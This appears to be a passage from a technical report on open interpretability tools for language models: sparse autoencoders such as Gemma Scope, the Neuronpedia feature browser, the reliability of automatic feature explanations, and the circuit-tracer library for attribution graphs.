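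| Llama Scope, by He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | about 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | about 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, up to 27B | about 1 million |
| Anthropic's 2024 SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million |

The SAEs in the first row used 300 million tokens each, far fewer than those in Gemma Scope. Memory explains part of the gap in width. Training a 131,072-feature SAE on Llama 3.1 8B takes about 17 GB for the SAE at 32-bit precision and 16 GB for the language model, so both fit on an 80 GB GPU. An SAE with a million features would need about 137 GB by itself. Public libraries are enough for studying SAE methods on small and medium models, but a group that wants million-feature SAEs for larger models needs more GPUs and code to split the SAE across them.

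### Using SAEs that a lab has trained

Most researchers who want to study a model's features can use SAEs that others have already trained. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different levels of sparsity are counted separately. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. New sets of SAEs were still appearing in May and June 2026 on Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features.

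A reader commenting on *EIS XIII*, a critical review of Anthropic's SAE research from about May 2024, said that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but not "the scaling experiment". Published SAEs have partly changed that by letting outsiders compare features across model sizes, or across SAEs of different widths, without training their own.

Researchers can also use published SAEs to develop new methods. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstructions makes the model worse at predicting text. Earlier work tried to fix this by training the SAE differently. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left a trained SAE unchanged and adjusted the language model around it with a small set of extra weights. They tested this on the Gemma Scope SAEs, across several widths, sparsity levels and model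 sizes.

Users have to accept most of the lab's choices. Lieberum and colleagues trained mainly on text resembling Gemma's own pretraining data, which Google has not published, so outsiders can't find out how the features would change if that data contained more medical text or no computer code. The first release also covered only three layers of one chat model, so anyone studying refusals or jailbreaks mostly had to rely on SAEs trained on the base model, which had not been trained to chat.

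Google DeepMind fixed the second problem in Gemma Scope 2 by training each SAE further on conversations. It used public collections of user prompts and had Gemma write the responses, so outsiders could do something similar with their own data. Further training takes much less computing power than training an SAE from scratch, but the new SAE keeps the original's width and many of its features.

Changing the SAE method usually requires training new SAEs. Some recent designs, for example, reward features that stay active across neighbouring tokens, because a text's topic changes more slowly than its words. Training these SAEs requires keeping activations in pairs or in order, which ordinary shuffling does not do. A researcher developing such a design needs training code and the model's activations, and can use published SAEs only for comparison.

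### Testing whether an SAE is any good

Developers usually report how many features are active on a typical token and how well the SAE reconstructs activations. They also insert the reconstructions into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. These numbers are easy to compute, but McDougall and colleagues write that researchers still have no agreed measure of SAE quality.

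Feature splitting shows why the usual metrics can mislead. A small SAE may have one feature for cities, while a larger SAE may also have a separate feature for Paris. The city feature may then stop responding to Paris, which researchers call feature absorption. The SAE looks sparser because one fewer feature is active, but someone who relies on the city feature to detect cities will miss Paris.

Matryoshka SAEs address both problems. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first features in the list to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features, training minimises the sum of the errors at several sizes:

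$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

*A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* used a modified copy of SAELens, and its SAEs have nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The first 128 features have to cover as much as possible, so they tend to represent common, general concepts, and training favors a city feature that keeps responding to Paris.

Results from SAEBench, a public set of tests from 2025, support the Matryoshka design. SAEBench compares hundreds of open SAEs on the usual measures, on practical tasks, and on how well they separate concepts. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other types on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with size. More generally, better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Google DeepMind then used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 and credits it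 with fixing some flaws in the first release.

Nobody has a complete list of the correct features for a real language model. SynthSAEBench avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features, so a researcher can count how many of them an SAE recovers. SAELens includes a tutorial for it. Such a test is also easy to automate. In one overnight run, Claude changed the training method and raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed features and false detections, from 0.88 to 0.95. But a method that works well on artificial data may work less well on a language model, whose features may have a different structure.

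These tests can rank SAEs, but they don't show whether SAEs are worth using. Most features in Yeung's GPT-2 small experiment did not reappear with a new random seed, which suggests that many depend on chance as well as on the model. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs miss some features entirely, and they list comparisons with simpler methods among the open problems. They remain interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and trace circuits but are less excited about inventing new types of SAE. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority by the time of that release.

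This is a reason for university groups to share a few well-tested sets of SAEs rather than each build a large training pipeline. Software for collecting activations should stay useful even if SAEs fall out of use, because linear probes and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also learn from activations. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, collected 3 billion activations overnight from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, as described in its *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*.

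## Neuronpedia and the labs' feature browsers

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but not named. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353 in Anthropic's largest SAE. With so many features, researchers need a way to search for the few relevant to their question and a page of evidence about each one. Anthropic and OpenAI built such browsers for their own staff and published parts of them. Outside researchers mostly use Neuronpedia, a public site that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023.

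### How a feature dashboard is made

The page of evidence about one feature is its dashboard. It usually shows the texts where the feature is most active, with each token shaded by strength, and the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. It also shows how often the feature is active and a short explanation, normally by a language model. The software behind it works in four steps:

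1. Run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, and keep the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues used two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, instead of Anthropic's own training data. They also kept random examples from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. These matter because a feature can be less specific at low strength. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's weaker examples, for instance, included other bridges and monuments.
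2. Compute the promoted tokens. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the product $W_U W^{dec}_i$ gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the highest numbers belong to the tokens that feature $i$ promotes most. This leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, so it is more informative near the end of the model.
3. Ask a language model for an explanation. Neuronpedia's automatic pipeline, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, reproduced it, gives the model the five top texts with the feature's activation beside each token.
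4. Score the explanation by testing whether it helps a second language model predict when the feature is active.

The original scoring method is simulation. The second model reads the explanation and some text, and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

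A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are useless. The following made-up example compares two explanations on one sentence:

| | We | saw | the | Golden | Gate | Bridge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "the Golden Gate Bridge" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Predicted from "the word 'bridge'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.77 |

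The second explanation is wrong, yet it scores nearly as well. Its score would fall if the test included sentences about other bridges, but a test of the feature's top texts and some random ones may not include any.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes two newer methods that require simpler judgements from the second model. In detection, the model decides whether a text contains anything that fits the explanation. In fuzzing, it receives a text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit.

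### What OpenAI and Anthropic have shown

OpenAI introduced explanation and simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied them to single neurons in GPT-2 XL before SAEs became common. OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons, along with visualization tools and code. It acknowledged that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. The paper's list of contributions also mentions internal interpretability infrastructure, a pipeline for finding top activations and several other interfaces, so the public neuron viewer was one part of a larger system.

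A year later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) presented an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. OpenAI published a browser showing documents that activate its features. It also released SAEs for GPT-2 small, which outsiders could run on any text, but they could only look at the GPT-4 features. OpenAI warned that many features had no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check interpretations. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions made the model perform like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

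Anthropic's catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet, released with the *Scaling Monosemanticity* paper, let readers open the features the paper discussed and explore maps of features with related meanings. It also showed 1,000 randomly chosen features from each of the three SAEs, according to a reader's comment on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. The random samples were useful because they showed ordinary features as well as impressive ones, but these 3,000 were fewer than one in 10,000 of the 39 million features Anthropic had trained. The team did not link to the examples for one harm-related feature because the texts were unpleasant.

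Anthropic's staff could do much more. Templeton and colleagues credit researchers with building a server that ran the SAEs, pages showing which features were active on a new prompt, a steering interface, and a tool for finding images that activated a feature. Others scaled the dashboards to millions of features.

One experiment shows why live access matters. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't delete a word from its prompt. They looked at the features active just before the answer and found one for internal conflict. They then clamped this feature, which means holding it at a chosen value $c$:

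$$x' = x + \left(c - f_i(x)\right) W^{dec}_i$$

Clamping the feature changes the residual stream $x$ only along the feature's direction and keeps everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. With the feature clamped to twice its highest observed value, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget it. Readers of the public catalogue could view the feature's examples but not run the prompt or repeat the clamping.

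The team also searched for concepts that had no feature. They gave Claude prompts that named London boroughs, collected the five most active features for each and had Claude explain them, and a person then checked the explanations. Only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest SAE, even though Claude could list them all. Outsiders could not have obtained that figure from the published sample.

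### Neuronpedia: from a game to a research platform

Neuronpedia began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It used data and code from OpenAI, along with data from Neuroscope, Nanda's earlier collection of neuron examples. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls turning it into a role-playing game in which players explained neurons and a language model scored their answers. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin hoped to use them to train better explainer models, but he came to think the game served only one narrow research question.

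In early 2024 he closed the game and, on Joseph Bloom's advice, began building tools for SAE researchers. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, Anthropic had published dashboards with its SAE research, Callum McDougall reproduced them in a public library called SAE Vis, and Neuronpedia used that library for its new dashboards. Anthropic's published design was enough for outsiders to rebuild the tool, and they did so quickly.

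In March 2024, Neuronpedia opened an API that lets programs request its data and functions. At first, Lin asked people not to call it 100,000 times in a loop and offered to send them the data directly. On 31 March 2025, he released the site's code and more than 4 TB of data covering 11 models, over 60 million features and similar objects, and over 50 million explanations. A research group could now run a private copy with its own model and SAEs.

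By late November 2026, Neuronpedia held more than 5 TB of data and let users search over 50 million features or vectors. Its storage is much smaller than the 110 petabytes behind Gemma Scope 2 because a browser keeps selected examples and discards the rest of the activations. The site had also returned to neurons, with pages for 8.6 million of them in nine models and 1.3 million community-written explanations.

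Neuronpedia listed more than 40 models, from Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small upwards. Several have between 27 and 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Olmo 3 32B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also listed. Llama 3.3 70B was the site's biggest model when it arrived in November 2025. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that it came with an SAE from Goodfire for one layer. Users could send up to four prompts at a time, each of at most 256 tokens, which is plenty for checking a feature but makes it awkward to study long conversations.

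A listed model may not support every function. Steering for Llama 3.3 70B arrived about ten days after the dashboards, and Gemma 2 27B at first had dashboards for only three layers. A separate page lists the models and SAEs that the site can run live.

### Looking for a cat feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Gemma 2 2B has a feature for cats. Typing "cats" into the search box finds features whose explanations have a similar meaning. This works only if the explanations are good, so the researcher can also enter "The kitten slept on the sofa" and see which features are most active on that sentence. A cat feature with a misleading explanation would appear in the second search but probably not in the first.

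The researcher then opens a promising feature. If its top texts all contain the word "cat", it may represent the animal or just the spelling. Promoted tokens such as "meow" and "paw" would suggest the animal. If the feature is active on a large share of all tokens, it is unlikely to be about cats.

Top examples can mislead, so the next step is to test the feature on new text. "The kitten slept" should activate an animal feature even without the word "cat", while "the cat command prints a file" should not. A Spanish sentence would show whether the feature works across languages. These tests take seconds because Neuronpedia keeps the model and SAE running on its servers.

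After seeing when a feature is active, a researcher can use steering to test what it can cause. The researcher adds the feature's direction to the model's activations at a chosen strength and compares the new output with the normal one. Fixing the random seed makes the comparison easier to repeat. If steering with a cat feature makes the model answer a question about holidays by writing about cats, the direction can influence the output as expected. This does not prove that the model normally relies on the feature when it writes about cats, because steering often pushes activations well beyond their usual range.

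Every dashboard has its own link, so the researcher can send it to a colleague, add it to a shared list or embed it in a web page. Someone who needs to test thousands of features can do the same work through the API.

### A place for labs and academics to publish

A large part of Neuronpedia's appeal as a publishing venue is that a paper can link to the features it describes, and readers can check them without installing software or renting a GPU. By November 2026 the site hosted releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Goodfire. It also hosted work from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, Stanford, EleutherAI and individuals such as David Chanin, who has contributed SAEs for several models.

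New research often requires new functions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) describes a release with OpenAI for a small model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code, with most of its weights set to zero. The usual explainers gave labels like "snippets of code", which are true of everything the model reads, so the Neuronpedia team wrote a new explainer that produced labels such as "for loop and its iterable". Negative activations also had meanings in this model, so the team made a dashboard that displays both negative and positive activations. One neuron activated most negatively on the function `sorted` and most positively on the keyword `for`.

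The team warned users that this work had not yet been fully validated. Publishing a result on Neuronpedia makes it easier to examine, but does not mean it has been peer reviewed.

Anthropic's first collaboration with Neuronpedia, in June 2025, made attribution graphs available to the public. The site has since added Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and its Jacobian Lens, another method for reading activations. The labs have brought their methods to Neuronpedia but not their flagship models. The site's November 2026 list of models has no Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI's entries are GPT-2 small, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and the Python model.

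### Funding and a small team

Lin started with a three-month grant and paid some of the server bills himself. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, then funded a year of full-time work. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Anthropic therefore helps fund a site that also publishes Anthropic's research. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't judge how much the site depends on any one funder.

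Decode Research, a small organisation, builds and runs the site. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the primary contributor, and Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* credits Curt Tigges as Decode's science lead. Lin acknowledged in 2025 that the team's engineering time limited how many collaborations it could take on. The team had put most other major changes on hold for two months to prepare the code for release. He hoped outside researchers would write more of the code for their own projects, but expected his team to keep writing most of it in the near term.

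If Neuronpedia's team lost its funding, the open code and data exports would let someone else rebuild the site. But the new operator would have to pay for the servers that run the models, and links in published papers would break unless the operator took over the original web address. Research groups can reduce this risk by keeping copies of the data they cite.

### Errors in automatic explanations

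Neuronpedia's public data has let outsiders check its explanations, which they can't do for the labels that lab staff use internally. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from one Gemma Scope 2 SAE, at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for 23 of the other 45 (11.5% of the full sample) and inaccurate for 22.

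Most of these failures occurred because the features had no pattern for an explainer to summarise. The sample also came from a single SAE with 262,000 features. Meng and colleagues found more good explanations among its first features, as expected from Matryoshka training. Even so, researchers who search this SAE by keyword should expect many wrong labels.

In an earlier test of several models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how well Neuronpedia's descriptions predicted which inputs activate a feature. They used 360 features from each model, and the average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.49. Their own descriptions, generated from the same top texts, did about equally well, so the weakness lies more in the method than in Neuronpedia's use of it. Neuronpedia has since replaced many of its Gemma Scope labels with ones from newer explainer models.

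The scores attached to explanations can also be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording the explanations made little difference to simulation scores. Drawing a different random set of activating texts changed the scores so much that the top ten features from two draws overlapped no more than expected by chance. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A small difference in average score between two SAEs is therefore weak evidence that one is more interpretable.

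Chen found a flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small. Each text that activates the feature is a 17-token excerpt, usually with the strongest activation in the middle. The middle token is therefore almost always marked in these texts and almost never marked in the others. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Across 500 random features, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

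The site had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in the non-activating texts had been placed at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, and its lead over the language models would not have been statistically significant. There was no sign that the language models used the shortcut in the few cases that could test this.

OpenAI's 2023 neuron data has a similar weakness, because it lists the top-activating texts first. Predicting activity only on the first five texts gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

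Chen also ran simulation on ordinary text cut at random points, so that position gave no clue to where a feature was active. One commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations over 49 features, compared with 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled among features. The explanations therefore contain information about when features are active, but a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

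## circuit-tracer: a lab method rebuilt as a public library

A feature dashboard describes one feature at a time. To learn how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers also need to know which features influenced which others. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for working this out. A small team then replaced the parts that depended on Anthropic's own models, and nine weeks after publication anyone could run the method on a small open-weight model in a browser.

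### Transcoders in place of MLPs

SAE features are hard to trace from one layer to the next because an MLP often sits between them. The MLP has thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one feature depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from the same input, using only a few active features.

University researchers had already built circuits this way. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders as substitutes for MLP layers; the two lead authors were at Yale and Columbia. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write that Anthropic's graphs follow essentially the same logic, extended to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A feature in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP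 and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. A feature can write to many layers, so the graph needs fewer nodes for a concept that several MLPs would otherwise pass along.

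Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its smallest commercial model at the time. The researchers could then replace all of a model's MLPs at once with its CLT. With the largest CLT in place, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

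That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and each layer norm's denominator at their values from the original run. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and its features affect each other linearly, so doubling one feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to the input of a later one.

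### Computing an edge

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

The source's activation is $a_s$, and $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ maps that vector through the residual stream and the frozen attention to the target's layer and token position. $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction the target reads. An edge is therefore strong when the source is very active and its vector arrives pointing in that direction.

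A target's incoming edges add up to its input. In a made-up example, a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1.2 from a feature that promotes capital cities, and −0.3 from an error node. Its input is 2.9, so it is active if its threshold is 1. Without the Texas feature, the input would be 0.9 and the Austin feature would be off.

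One backward pass from a target gives the edges from all earlier nodes. Some earlier methods instead switched off each feature in turn and reran the model. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the explained behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and a researcher groups similar features by hand.

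Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows the information that moves from one token to another but not why the model's attention moved it.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out the state first.

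The model showed signs of using both a two-step route and a shortcut to get from Dallas to "Austin". In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name features then strengthened features that promote "Austin". The shortcut led from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

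Because a graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested this account on Claude itself. They chose groups of features in advance, then set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote capitals largely unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made Claude continue with something other than a capital.

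The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed Texas and activated California in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an internal representation of the state. The intervention method holds activations in earlier layers at set values, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so the changes in Claude's final answer are the most important evidence.

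The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Rebuilding it for open models

Along with the papers of 27 March 2025, Anthropic published guidance on training cross-layer transcoders, details of the pruning method and code for displaying graphs. Outsiders could read how the method worked and open Anthropic's finished graphs, but they could not trace a new prompt because Anthropic did not release Haiku or its transcoders.

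The missing software, a library called circuit-tracer, came out on 29 May. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the Anthropic Fellows program, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The release covered the models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The team first needed transcoders for these models. For Gemma, it used those Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists others that the team trained itself, for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Most are per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP and are easier to train than CLTs. The team later added CLTs for the Gemma and Llama models.

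Memory was the next problem. The larger CLT for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features. A feature in the first of the model's 26 layers needs 26 decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to, and a feature in the last layer needs one. With 2,304 numbers per vector and the features spread evenly over the layers, the decoders contain nearly 80 billion numbers, about 30 times as many as the model has weights. At two bytes per number, they would take up about 160 GB.

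A single prompt activates only a small share of those features, so circuit-tracer keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed. It therefore uses roughly as much GPU memory as the language model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google Colab, an online notebook service, offers 15 GB for free. The whole model has to fit on one GPU.

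Long prompts cause a separate problem because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. Doubling the number of nodes quadruples the size of the table of possible edges. Users can limit how many features the library traces. The package page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, which a developer published from a separate copy of the code, gives a default limit of 7,500 features. The software handles 256 at a time, so tracing 7,500 features takes about 30 batches of backward passes.

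The library builds on the public tools that academics already used. By default, its model class extends TransformerLens's HookedTransformer, and a slower experimental version uses nnsight to support more models. This code, adapted from the paper, traces the Dallas prompt and then switches off six features:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
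prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
graph = attribute(model=model, prompt=prompt)

texas = [(4, 13154), (7, 6861), (14, 2268),
         (16, 25), (19, 7477), (20, 15589)]
changes = [(layer, 9, feature, 0.0) for layer, feature in texas]
logits, activations = model.feature_intervention(prompt, changes)
```

Each pair in `texas` gives a layer and a feature number, taken from the team's annotated graph of this prompt. The 9 is the position of "Dallas".

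The interface needed less new work because Anthropic had released its own interface. Users click on a node to see its strongest connections and example texts, and can save and group the nodes that matter. Neuronpedia put this on the web and added explanations of the features. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia's usual explainer did badly on features that predict the next word. For one feature, it produced the label "citation numbers", although the token after each top example was "8". The Neuronpedia team wrote a new explainer that also considers the tokens that follow, and it produced the label "say 8".

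### What the library's own tests found

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Texas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with the larger CLT. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441 on a version of the Dallas prompt. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to 10 times their original strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The result matches the one from Claude, but with such extreme multipliers it shows what the features can do more clearly than how much the model normally relies on them.

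They also reproduced a finding about languages. Gemma completes the Spanish for "Michael Jordan plays" with "baloncesto", and its graph contains separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. Setting the Spanish features to −2 times their normal value made the model continue in English.

The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools of this kind. But both case studies in the paper use Gemma 2 2B, so they don't show whether graphs of the 14-billion-parameter model are informative. The paper gives no timings, but Lin wrote in June 2025 that Neuronpedia produced a Gemma graph in a few seconds and that users had already made almost 5,000 graphs.

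### Five organisations check the method

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, published in August 2025 by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, describes attempts by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research to reproduce and extend circuit tracing. Lindsey and Ameisen had helped invent the method, so this was not a fully independent test. However, EleutherAI had written its own public library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire had built a private version.

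They confirmed many of the original findings on small models. Gemma 2 2B used both the route through Texas and a shortcut, as Claude Haiku had. Llama 3.2 1B had features for where a clause ends, and changing them altered how the model continued an ambiguous sentence. The behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were weaker.

In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire trained CLTs on GPT-2 small to study a task whose circuit other researchers had already worked out. The task is to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Many features were sensible, such as one that responds to years ending near 11 and promotes larger numbers. But one promoted even numbers after odd years, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's account of the circuit differed somewhat from the earlier one, probably because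 sparse transcoders favour features that respond to a narrow range of inputs.

The replication also exposed serious limits. Earlier research had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition did not recover the helix, but instead contained features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. A transcoder can evidently reproduce an MLP's outputs while breaking up the structure the model uses to produce them.

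Each graph explains only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, so much of the influence came from error nodes that the researchers could not follow the important paths.

Four teams divided up the work of comparing eleven types of transcoder, according to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. They judged them mainly by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens and not from errors. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Several cheaper or seemingly better designs disappointed:

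| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders | Better reconstruction but no clear gain in replacement score on GPT-2, and some gain on Llama 3.2 1B |
| Sharing weights between a CLT's layers to save memory | About as good as per-layer transcoders, and level with CLTs once the linear connection was added |
| Training further to match the model's predictions | Predictions moved closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705 |

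The last result is a warning that a replacement can get better at predicting the next word without better explaining how the original model predicts it.

Version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, released with the report, added support for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), used less memory, improved text generation and worked better with new models. Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3 4B, at first for prompts of up to 64 tokens, and let users steer features from a Gemma graph. Suppressing the Texas step made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York.

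### Training code for cross-layer transcoders

circuit-tracer does not train transcoders, so researchers studying an unsupported model need other software. EleutherAI released clt-training, a library designed for people with few GPUs, alongside the August report. CLT-Forge followed in 2026.

The report explains that this training is demanding because activations take up so much storage. Saving the inputs and outputs of all the MLPs in Llama 3.2 1B takes 131,072 bytes per token at 16-bit precision (16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes). A billion tokens would need 131 TB, so most researchers will generate activations during training instead. Skipping shuffling made training less stable but had little effect on the final result, which suggests that small groups don't need a pipeline like Anthropic's for this purpose.

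GPU memory is harder to save because a CLT has so many decoder weights. The teams stored the weights as 16-bit numbers but generally needed 32 bits for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. When they split the decoders across GPUs, they could greatly reduce the traffic between GPUs by sending only the indices and strengths of the active features.

They also found that training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph, then pruning the graph, preserved more of the computation than making the transcoder as sparse as the graph from the start.

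### Anthropic's releases in 2026

Anthropic released three more interpretability tools between May and July 2026, and Neuronpedia hosts versions of all three. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate an activation into a written description. HeadVis (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is a browser for attention heads, similar to a feature dashboard.

The Jacobian Lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say later. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens found "spider" in Claude's activations, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

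| Tool | Anthropic's paper | Code | Trained parts | Open models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | 27 March 2025 | Display code with the paper, full library on 29 May | Transcoders | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at first | Nine weeks from paper to library |
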